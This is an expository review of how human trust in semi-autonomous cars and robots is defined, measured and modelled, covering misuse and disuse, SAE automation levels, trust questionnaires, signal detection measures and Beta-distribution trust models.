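# Calibrating human trust in semi-autonomous robots and vehicles

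## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

Semi-autonomous robots and vehicles do part of a task themselves while a person supervises, assists or takes over. For example, a car might steer within its lane and keep its distance from the traffic ahead while the driver watches the road. Suppose such a car drives well on a clear motorway but poorly in roadworks, where temporary lane markings cross the old ones. Its driver has used it for months, almost always on clear motorway, and trusts it equally in both places. That trust is justified on the clear motorway, but in roadworks it means the driver is looking elsewhere when they need to intervene. Another driver, after one fright in roadworks, might stop using the system altogether and lose its help on the roads it handles well.

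Both drivers have a problem with trust calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem among pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators. It now concerns anyone who works beside a robot arm or drives a recent car.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most work on the subject starts from *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is leaving the machine in charge or stepping in. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs in a given situation.

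Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See object that these definitions mix trust with everything else that affects behaviour. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver believes that the car held its lane on the last fifty trips, comes to trust it, intends to use it today, and then may or may not switch it on.

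Trust and reliance can diverge at the last two steps. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A warehouse worker who supervises four robots may doubt one of them but let it run because the other three need attention. An observer who saw only the behaviour would conclude that the worker trusts all four. Researchers therefore measure trust separately from reliance, often with questionnaires.

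Whether people rely on a machine depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in it. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to use manual control, and operators with little self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. In a study of a navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system whose performance was based on their behaviour and was exactly as good.

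A person deciding whether to rely on a machine therefore has to consider their own ability as well as the machine's. Suppose two people both correctly believe that a machine succeeds at some task 60% of the time. The one who would succeed 40% of the time should usually let it work, and the one who would succeed 95% of the time should usually not.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the overall correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds what the machine's performance warrants is overtrust, and trust that falls short is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust").

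Resolution is how far trust changes as capability changes. Suppose a driving system responds correctly 90% of the time in dry weather and 60% in rain, and its driver expects 75% in both. If half of the driving is in rain, the system also averages 75%, so the driver is perfectly calibrated on average but expects 15 points too little in dry weather and 15 points too much in rain. The driver's trust has no resolution, because it stays the same while the system's capability changes by 30 points. A driver who expected 70% in dry weather and 40% in rain would have good resolution but poor calibration, because the expectation changes with the weather but is always 20 points too low.

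Strictly, these percentages are beliefs, and trust is an attitude that develops from them. The percentages still show why an average is a poor test. Undertrust in the dry and overtrust in the rain cancel out in the average, but on the road the first causes some inconvenience and the second can cause a crash.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts the lane keeping and the automatic braking separately, each according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust follows the system's ability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings. The driver in the roadworks lacks temporal specificity, because that driver's trust reflects months of good performance and does not change when the cones appear.

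People can, to some extent, trust different parts of a system to different degrees. Lee and See report laboratory studies of simulated process plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. They also cite a study in which pilots who knew that an aircraft-prediction display was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the display and the raw data. How finely operators make these distinctions depends on the information they receive and their goals.

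Lee and See divide the information that trust can be based on into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A driver using automated steering could learn to be wary of roadworks from a near miss (performance), from knowing that the car steers by painted lines (process), or from a manual that limits the feature to ordinary motorways (purpose). Information about process and purpose is available before anything has gone wrong, which is a large advantage where the first failure could be fatal.

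Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, whose abilities people can judge. The two can conflict, since a complex algorithm may perform better but be so hard to understand that its users cannot tell when to step in. In some circumstances, a simpler, less capable machine would give a better result. They raise this trade-off as a topic for research and do not claim to have measured it.

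### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation gave errors of reliance their usual names. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. Pilots did not take manual control while the autopilot flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene as a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course and run aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers.

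Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm detects 99% of dangerous situations but also sounds in 1% of safe ones. In 1,000 situations, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. A person who learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time but will miss the real danger.

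Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, and misuse and disuse become more likely. Investigators who conclude only that the operator relied too much on the automation may therefore miss the design or management decision that led to the overreliance.

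*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of trust in highly automated driving, describes perfectly calibrated trust as a state without misuse or disuse. This is a reasonable description of the ideal but a weaker test for it, because behaviour depends on more than trust. A driver may watch the road out of habit, or for fear of a fine, while trusting the car far too much.

### What automation leaves to people

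In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the work that automation leaves to people is often the hardest. She wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks the designers could not think how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

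Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with few movements, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced again. The takeover also tends to come when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

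Taking over from an automatic system also requires knowing what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at short notice has no time for this and must act on minimal information. The same problem applies to a driver who looks up from a phone, although Bainbridge was not writing about cars.

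Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation well. Drawing on vigilance research from the 1950s, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Lee and See report later experiments in which operators whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures, while those who also had other tasks came to trust highly reliable automation too much and missed failures. Further studies with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave the same result. Bainbridge's half-hour is therefore better read as a warning than as a fixed limit. The later findings are still worrying for cars, because a driver with nothing to do will usually take up another task.

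Bainbridge's paper also describes operators who refused automation. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skill and to the confidence it gives them that they can take over. Raising these operators' trust in the machine might therefore not have changed their behavior.

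Practice is the obvious remedy, but she argued that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. She called this perhaps the final irony. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her argument to the field's other standard remedies (training, procedures and design), which they say can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

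### Who watches and who takes over

The arrangement that Bainbridge criticised is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine acts and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ten-step scale of how such work can be divided. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone. Near the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One step higher, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it in time. This difference matters for trust because, if the supervisor is distracted and does not respond, a machine that needs approval will not act, while one that can only be vetoed will.

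The usual scale for cars is J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. It runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in what the person must do.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who must take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
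| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car; the person must stay ready to respond | The person, after a request from the car |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | The car, which must reach a safe state by itself |

At Level 2, the driver must supervise the system and take over all of the driving immediately whenever necessary, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide to the SAE scheme by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving within its limits, and the person becomes what SAE calls the fallback-ready user. If the car cannot cope with a fault or with leaving those limits, it issues a takeover request. The older edition of the scheme (SAE International, 2016) expected a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must handle these situations without a person's help, so a sleeping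 passenger creates no danger by failing to respond.

Every feature at these levels works within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. The domain is a rough public statement of where the machine should be trustworthy. It helps drivers calibrate their trust only if they know its boundary and can recognise it from behind the wheel. Performance may also vary a good deal within the domain.

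The levels also describe duties, which people may neglect. The 2021 edition of the standard, issued jointly by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization, defines each role by what the system's design expects of a person. In its example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The label "Level 2" therefore doesn't guarantee that the driver is paying attention, and investigators have blamed several crashes on drivers who relied too heavily on such systems. Levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment. One car may offer a Level 2 feature and a Level 3 feature on the same trip, and its driver has to know which is on.

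### The loop between person and machine

Trust affects reliance, and reliance affects trust, because people learn about a machine largely by using it. Lee and See describe how two people with slightly different first impressions of a system can end up with very different levels of trust. One switches it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other stays in manual control and sees nothing that would change a low opinion. The effect is strongest where the machine carries out actions, as a robot arm or a self-steering car does. A person can check the possible hazards a system highlights without relying on it, but can hardly judge a car's steering without letting it steer.

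A machine that models its user can help calibrate that person's trust through a repeating cycle of five steps. It predicts what the person is about to do, estimates how likely it is to perform its own task correctly, signals that estimate, shifts control towards whichever of the two is better placed, and observes how the person's trust changes. For example, as a car approaches roadworks, a camera shows that the driver is looking down and is unlikely to notice the cones. The steering software detects lane markings it cannot interpret. The car sounds a warning early enough for the driver to respond, and hands over the steering once the driver is watching the road and holding the wheel. On the next trip, it records whether the driver looks up at the first cone or has stopped using the system.

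## How trust is measured

A car or robot needs an estimate of a person's trust to adapt to it, and researchers need one to tell whether a new warning has helped. Trust is an attitude that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), self-reports are the most common method in research on robots because they are cheap, easy to repeat and well studied.

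Questionnaires record beliefs and attitudes, behavioural measures record reliance, and bodily signals record a physical state that may be unrelated to trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of existing methods, warns that researchers often call whatever they have measured "trust". Two teams can then get conflicting results because one measured how reliable people thought a machine was and the other measured how willing they were to depend on it.

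### Questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) reported the work behind the most widely used trust questionnaire, which appeared in a journal in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust and seven express trust. To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

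*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this score behaves as a measure of trust should. In the first study, 270 people in the United States each read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. The car that performed well scored 1.6 standard deviations higher than the one that performed badly, and the gap for the other two systems was 1.9. A statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in how strongly people intended to follow the system, and the trust score was its only significant predictor. These are good results for the questionnaire, but the participants only read about the systems and stated an intention, and they might act differently in a moving car.

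Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The order of the statements may contribute to the skew, because all five distrust statements come first and early answers can affect later ones. Shuffling the statements for each participant would cancel out any consistent effect of order, but not other sources of bias. A positive skew does less harm when researchers compare two designs than when they treat an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that people trust a machine.

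Averaging trust and distrust together also hides differences between people. Someone who answers 6 to all 12 statements gets a score of 4.3, close to the 4 of a person with no strong view. The first person may have answered carelessly, or may be both confident in the system and wary of it. McGrath and colleagues found that the answers fall into two groups, roughly trust and distrust, so reporting a score for each would distinguish this person from someone with no strong view.

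Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, criticised how Jian and colleagues developed their trust scale. Jian's team tested how single words related to trust, but the final questionnaire consists of statements. The team did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Later researchers have often changed the questionnaire further. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

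In Bonnie Muir's older and much shorter questionnaire, people rate how predictable and dependable a machine is, how much faith they have in its future performance, and how much they trust it overall. Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, made for robots, uses percentages. One item, as worded in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), is what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. This format lets researchers compare the answer with the robot's record. A person who answers 90% about a robot that worked 70% of the time has overestimated it by 20 points.

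Neither questionnaire has much to do with standing next to a moving robot arm. Charalambous (2014) studied the human side of industrial robot work in *The development of a human factors tool for the successful implementation*, and later published a ten-item trust scale for it with colleagues. The items cover the robot's motion, its gripper and the person's sense of safety. A typical item is "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A worker might think an arm is perfectly reliable and still give it a bad score because it swings too close.

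*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* reports an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1 for a version of this scale, which means that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too. High consistency is necessary for combining the items into one score, but it does not show that the score measures trust, since answers to ten questions about discomfort would also be consistent.

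Holthausen and colleagues published the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving in 2020. Drivers answer six items about one driving situation, such as a junction or an overtaking manoeuvre, including whether they would have performed better than the car and whether it drove well enough for them to do something else. They can therefore give different answers for a clear motorway and for roadworks, which they could not do if asked about the automation in general.

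TiA, a more general questionnaire, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system. Reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rated the questionnaire 62% and judged that its final items do not capture that definition.

Many researchers don't use the established scales. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) examined 34 studies of human-robot interaction and found that 26.5% used questions written for the study, 20.6% used validated questionnaires, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Questions written for one experiment may suit it well, but they make its results hard to compare with those of other studies.

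Long questionnaires also interrupt the task, so researchers usually hand them out at the end. An answer given after half an hour of driving may mostly reflect the last five minutes. One remedy is a shorter questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version of the Jian scale that predicted people's intentions in a similar way to the full scale. Another remedy is a single rating. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people marked their trust on a line after each of 40 trials, which gave the researchers a trust curve for each person. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared one question with two longer questionnaires in a medical triage scenario and found the single question about as sensitive to changes in trust. That scenario contained distinct breaks in trust, so the result may not hold for a slow decline.

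Surveys taken after an interaction miss changes in trust during it and may not match what users do. Models that estimate trust from sensor data are still underexplored and struggle to capture how trust changes. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, draw both findings from a 2025 systematic review of trust assessment in human-robot interaction by Giulio Campagna and Matthias Rehm.

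### Behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person intervenes. In a car, the software can log each time the driver brakes, steers or switches the system off, and researchers can divide that count by the distance driven or by the number of situations that might have called for intervention. They can also record how long the driver waited before intervening. However, a driver may brake because they have changed their mind about the route, and a driver who does nothing may be trusting, distracted or unaware that anything is wrong.

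Researchers can measure gaze even when the driver doesn't intervene. An eye tracker records where the driver is looking, and software sorts each moment into categories such as road, mirror or phone. Researchers might then score the share of time spent looking at the road or the average length of a glance away from it. Less time looking at the road often suggests more trust, but a driver can stare ahead while thinking about something else.

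With robots, researchers often measure movement and distance, such as how close a worker stands to the arm or how far the worker's head moves back as the arm approaches. In *Human-Robot Trust Assessment From Physical Apprehension Signals*, Hald (2021) used such signs of apprehension to look for drops in trust. Distance also depends on workstation size and where the parts are, so it is most useful for comparing the same person at the same task.

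For machines that recommend but do not act, trust can be measured by how often people accept the advice. In the memory experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants chose an image, saw a recommendation and then chose again. The first choice is needed to tell whether the recommendation changed the person's answer. Suppose that in 40 trials the aid agrees with a person's first choice 30 times, and the person switches to its answer in 6 of the other 10. The final answers match the aid's 90% of the time, but the person switched in only 60% of the trials where the aid disagreed. The 60% is a better measure of reliance, because in the 30 trials where the aid agreed, the person would have given the same answer without help.

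Campagna and colleagues combined several behavioural signals. Fourteen students and research staff each held a beaker while a robot arm poured the contents of another into it. The team told them the contents were hazardous chemicals, but used coarse salt. Over 16 rounds, software varied the arm's speed, its distance from the person's body and the height of its movement. After every round except the first, participants chose whether the new movement or their favourite so far increased their trust more. This gave 15 choices per person, or 210 in all.

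Motion sensors recorded the participants' heads and hands, and the team converted the data into scores from 0 to 1. The reaction-time score, for example, is the gap between the robot's start and the person's, divided by the duration of the robot's movement. If the robot takes 8 seconds and the person starts 2 seconds after it, the score is 0.25. The team estimated gaze from the direction of the head. A model used the changes in these scores, along with measures of how smoothly the robot moved, to predict which movement a participant had preferred. The best version was right 84% of the time.

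The figure may overstate how well the method works. To enlarge a small dataset, the team added 630 synthetic samples, each labelled to match the majority of its five nearest real ones. Any synthetic samples in the test data would have been easier to predict than real choices. The team also balanced its test splits by answer, not by participant, so the model could be tested on people whose other choices it had already learned from. The results therefore don't show how well it would predict a new worker's choices. The model also predicts which of two movements a person prefers, and participants had to choose one even if they distrusted both.

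The study's most useful finding may be that people differed so much. One participant focused more on the task when the robot moved in a way they trusted, while another focused less, so a robot that applied one rule to everyone would misjudge how much some people trust it. Across the group, more head movement was associated with more trust, although some earlier researchers had treated head movement as a sign of discomfort.

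### Physiology

Researchers use bodily signals because they are continuous and hard to fake. Skin conductance rises with sweat gland activity. A chest strap or wrist sensor measures heart rate, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers remove the traces of blinks and muscle movements, cut the recording into short windows and calculate features for each, such as average heart rate or the strength of brain activity in a certain frequency band. They usually turn these features into a trust score by training a model to predict people's questionnaire answers, so the questionnaire's faults carry over to the score.

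Skin conductance and heart rate respond to arousal and mental effort, which have many causes besides distrust. A passenger who trusts a car completely may still have a racing heart on a fast bend, and a driver with a calm pulse may be trusting, bored or half asleep. Heat and physical work also raise both signals, regardless of how much a person trusts the robot beside them.

*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the signals are to interpret. In this simulator experiment, thirteen drivers took three automated drives over the same route while the researchers recorded their EEG and gaze. The car drove normally in the first. The other two, in random order, were an aggressive drive, in which the car clipped kerbs and overshot corners, and a hesitant one, in which it braked early and made long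 stops. The drivers completed the Jian questionnaire after each drive.

Reported trust fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one, whereas EEG activity over the front of the brain fell in both. Long fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot for more than 400 milliseconds, increased most in the hesitant drive, even though it did not significantly lower reported trust. There were 115 in the normal drive, 134 in the aggressive one and 201 in the hesitant one.

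Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations may reflect less trust in the car's decisions. A simpler explanation is that a car that stops and creeps may take longer to finish the route, which leaves more time for fixations to accumulate. The average fixation was shorter in the hesitant drive than in the normal one. The researchers call their findings preliminary and did not test how accurately the signals could predict a driver's trust.

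Larger samples help, but bodies also react differently from person to person. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports brain, skin, breathing and eye signals from 50 people during a game, and stresses the need to assess each person individually. A practical system would probably have to learn a user's normal range first. *Trust Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Hu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods used for cars and treats physiology as a complement to questionnaires, which seems right on this evidence.

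### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

To judge whether a person's trust is calibrated, researchers need a record of when the machine was right or wrong and what the person did or believed each time. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show on its own whether the trust was justified. For example, a worker who rates a robot 5 out of 7 trusts it too much if it drops every third part, and perhaps too little if it has never dropped one.

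Suppose that a person supervises a machine for 100 trials, and the machine errs in 20 of them.

| | Person intervenes | Person leaves the machine alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errs | 12 (hits) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Machine is correct | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct rejections) | 80 |

The machine erred in 20 of the 100 trials and the person intervened in 20, but the person missed 8 of the errors and interrupted the machine 8 times when it had made none. Counting interventions would not reveal these mistakes, because the two totals are equal. Someone who intervened in 20 trials at random would have the same total but catch only about 4 of the errors.

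Signal detection theory separates these cases, starting with two proportions. The hit rate is the share of the system's errors in which the person intervened, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct trials in which the person intervened, here 8 out of 80, or 0.10.

The theory assumes that in each trial the person forms an impression of how wrong things look, and intervenes if the impression is strong enough. Impressions vary, but on average they are stronger when the machine really is making an error. If they follow a bell curve in both cases, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages measures how well the person can tell errors from correct actions. This distance is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), in standard deviations:

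d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell errors from correct actions, as with the random supervisor. With a d′ of 1.5 and no bias toward either response, a person would respond correctly in about 78% of trials of each type.

The criterion, c, describes how strong the impression must be before the person acts:

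c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.5

A criterion of 0 is halfway between the two averages. A positive value means the person leans towards leaving the machine alone, and a negative value means they lean towards stepping in.

Leaning towards the machine can be the right choice. This machine is right four times as often as it is wrong, so if a miss and a needless intervention are equally harmful, the best criterion for this person would be about 0.9, which would make them even more reluctant to intervene than they are now. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the best criterion would be about −0.6. The person would then catch about 18 of the 20 errors but would also interrupt the machine needlessly about 35 times. Researchers therefore cannot call a criterion overtrusting or undertrusting until they have decided how harmful each kind of mistake is.

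Sensitivity resembles what Lee and See call resolution, but it describes reliance rather than trust. A driver might fail to correct an error because they trusted the car too much, had the sun in their eyes or noticed the error too late. To separate trust from the other causes, researchers can also ask people before each trial how likely the machine is to succeed. If the machine succeeds 80% of the time, a person who always answers 95% overestimates it by 15 points, regardless of whether they take over.

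The method also needs many errors to estimate the hit rate precisely. With only 20, an observed rate of 0.60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. When a person steps in early, the machine never finishes its action, so researchers have to work out what it would have done. In a simulator they can let the software continue without the person, but on a road they have to reconstruct the event.

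### Measures for a laboratory, a factory and a production car

Researchers can use nearly every measure of trust in a laboratory. They can decide in advance when the machine will fail, which gives them the record they need to calculate d′ and the criterion. They can give a validated questionnaire before and after the task and ask for single ratings in between. Participants can sit still enough for EEG. But laboratory tasks often lack real risk, and it is doubtful that participants are trusting the machine when they have nothing to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) found that experimenters often define trust but do not build the definition into the experiment. Researchers can give participants a stake, for example by offering a bonus that they lose if they rely on a wrong action by the machine.

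On a factory floor, workers can realistically fill in short questionnaires at the end of a shift, and Charalambous's items fit the work better than general ones. Robot controllers can log stops and overrides, and quality inspection can show when the robot misplaced a part. Skin and heart signals are less useful where people lift, sweat and wear gloves. Managers need to be careful with the logs, because a worker who thinks each stop counts against them may let the robot continue when they should stop it.

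Drivers cannot fill in 12 ratings at motorway speed, but a production car can record steering, braking and when the driver turns the system on or off. Many cars can also estimate gaze with a driver-monitoring camera. The car's errors are harder to record. Engineers can review moments when the driver took over, but an error that the driver ignored and that caused no harm may leave no trace, so the true hit rate is unknown.

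*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should measure drivers' experience by the range of situations they have met as well as by distance. The same approach would help with data from production cars. Driving ten thousand kilometres on clear motorway teaches a driver little about how the system handles roadworks, so a carmaker could compare how much the same driver watches the road in the two settings. A driver who looks away just as often in roadworks probably has not learned where the system is weak.

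## How trust changes with experience and how a machine can estimate it

People's trust changes as they gain experience with a machine, so one rating at the end of an experiment may not show how that trust developed or how easily it could change. Two workers may both rate a robot 5 out of 7, one after a year of steady work and the other after a single good morning. If the robot then drops a part, the second worker will probably change their rating more.

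Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, identify three patterns in earlier experiments. Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before. Failures usually change trust more than successes do. Trust stabilizes as a person keeps working with the same machine. A machine that records its successes and failures can use these patterns to estimate a person's trust without constantly asking about it.

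### Successes, failures and their timing

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, from late 2025, reports an experiment in which 30 students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall. In the other, it reported how many bricks were left in a storage area. The researchers scripted a success and then a failure in each task. After the failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, out of 100, changed as follows:

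| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell 19.5 points after the robot failed, having risen only 11.2 points after its earlier success. The robot also showed a happy face when it succeeded, so the face may explain part of the gain.

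The robot's failure to deliver hurt people's view of its ability more than their view of its manner. Their rating of how well it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41, while their ratings of its friendliness and communication fell only to the mid-60s.

The timing of a robot's successes and failures also affects trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, cite research by Munjal Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the same success raised trust more if it came earlier, and a failure lowered trust more if trust had been high. A robot that fails in front of a new and enthusiastic user may therefore lose the most trust.

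### A model with two counts

Guo and Yang describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. They work like running counts of good and bad experiences, and the average of the curve is the predicted trust:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds another fixed weight to β. The starting values represent what the person expects before using the machine. Suppose a person starts with α = 4 and β = 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2.5 to β.

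| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After five successes | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one failure | 9 | 4.5 | 0.67 |

One failure cancels five successes, and the robot would need 11 more successes to bring trust back to 0.82.

The model also reproduces how trust becomes more stable with experience. If the same person saw the robot fail on its first attempt, trust would drop from 0.67 to 0.47. If the failure came after 50 successes, trust would drop only from 0.96 to 0.92, because 2.5 is small compared with the experience the person has already built up.

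The order of events has no lasting effect in this model. A failure followed by five successes gives the same final counts as five successes followed by a failure, and so the same trust of 0.67. If a bad first impression persists in people, the model will not capture this effect.

After many trials, the starting values stop mattering and trust approaches a fixed level. For a machine that succeeds in a proportion r of its attempts, with success weight s and failure weight f, this level is:

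long-run trust = r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With the weights above, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.78, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time settles at 0.48. Trust would match the machine's reliability only for a person who gave failures and successes equal weight. Most of the people Guo and Yang studied gave failures more weight. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the machine too little, because a failure may do more harm than a success does good.

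Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people in a simulated surveillance task. Each person steered four drones and checked their pictures for threats, with help from a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model learned typical weights from the other 38 people, then adjusted those weights using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards.

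The root-mean-square prediction error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The error rose to 0.085 with a rating only every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 with one every second trial. The model therefore reduces the need to ask people for ratings but does not remove it.

The model also predicts some people's trust better than others'. Guo and Yang identified a group of "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and a group of "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. A record of successes and failures doesn't predict either group's trust well. The model also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that the person learns at once whether it succeeded. A software update would break the first assumption. A care robot that gives an elderly person the wrong appointment time could break the second, because the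 person may not discover the mistake until later.

People also hear about machines from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, so that a person's trust in a robot can change after a teammate reports how much they trust it. The model assumes that these reports are truthful.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

The Beta model does not use how often a supervisor takes over the controls, which is evidence about trust. *OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) presents a tracker that estimates an operator's trust in an aerial robot from these interventions, the robot's performance and occasional self-reports. Trust is a hidden variable in the tracker, so the software keeps a range of possible values and updates the probability of each.

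A simplified case with two levels of trust shows how the update works. Suppose the software starts by assigning equal probability to high and low trust, and that operators intervene 10% of the time when their trust is high and 40% of the time when it is low. If the operator intervenes, the probability of low trust rises from 50% to 80%. If the operator does nothing, it falls only to 40%. Inaction is weaker evidence here because operators at both levels usually leave the robot alone.

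When Guo and Yang ran OPTIMo on their drone data, its average error was 0.139, almost twice that of the Beta model. They had removed the interventions so that every model used only the robot's performance, so their comparison does not show how the full version of OPTIMo would have performed.

A Kalman filter makes a similar update for quantities that vary continuously. It predicts the next value, takes a measurement and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. For example, if the filter predicts a trust level of 0.60 and an estimate from the driver's gaze is 0.80, but with three times the variance of the prediction, the filter moves a quarter of the way, to 0.65.

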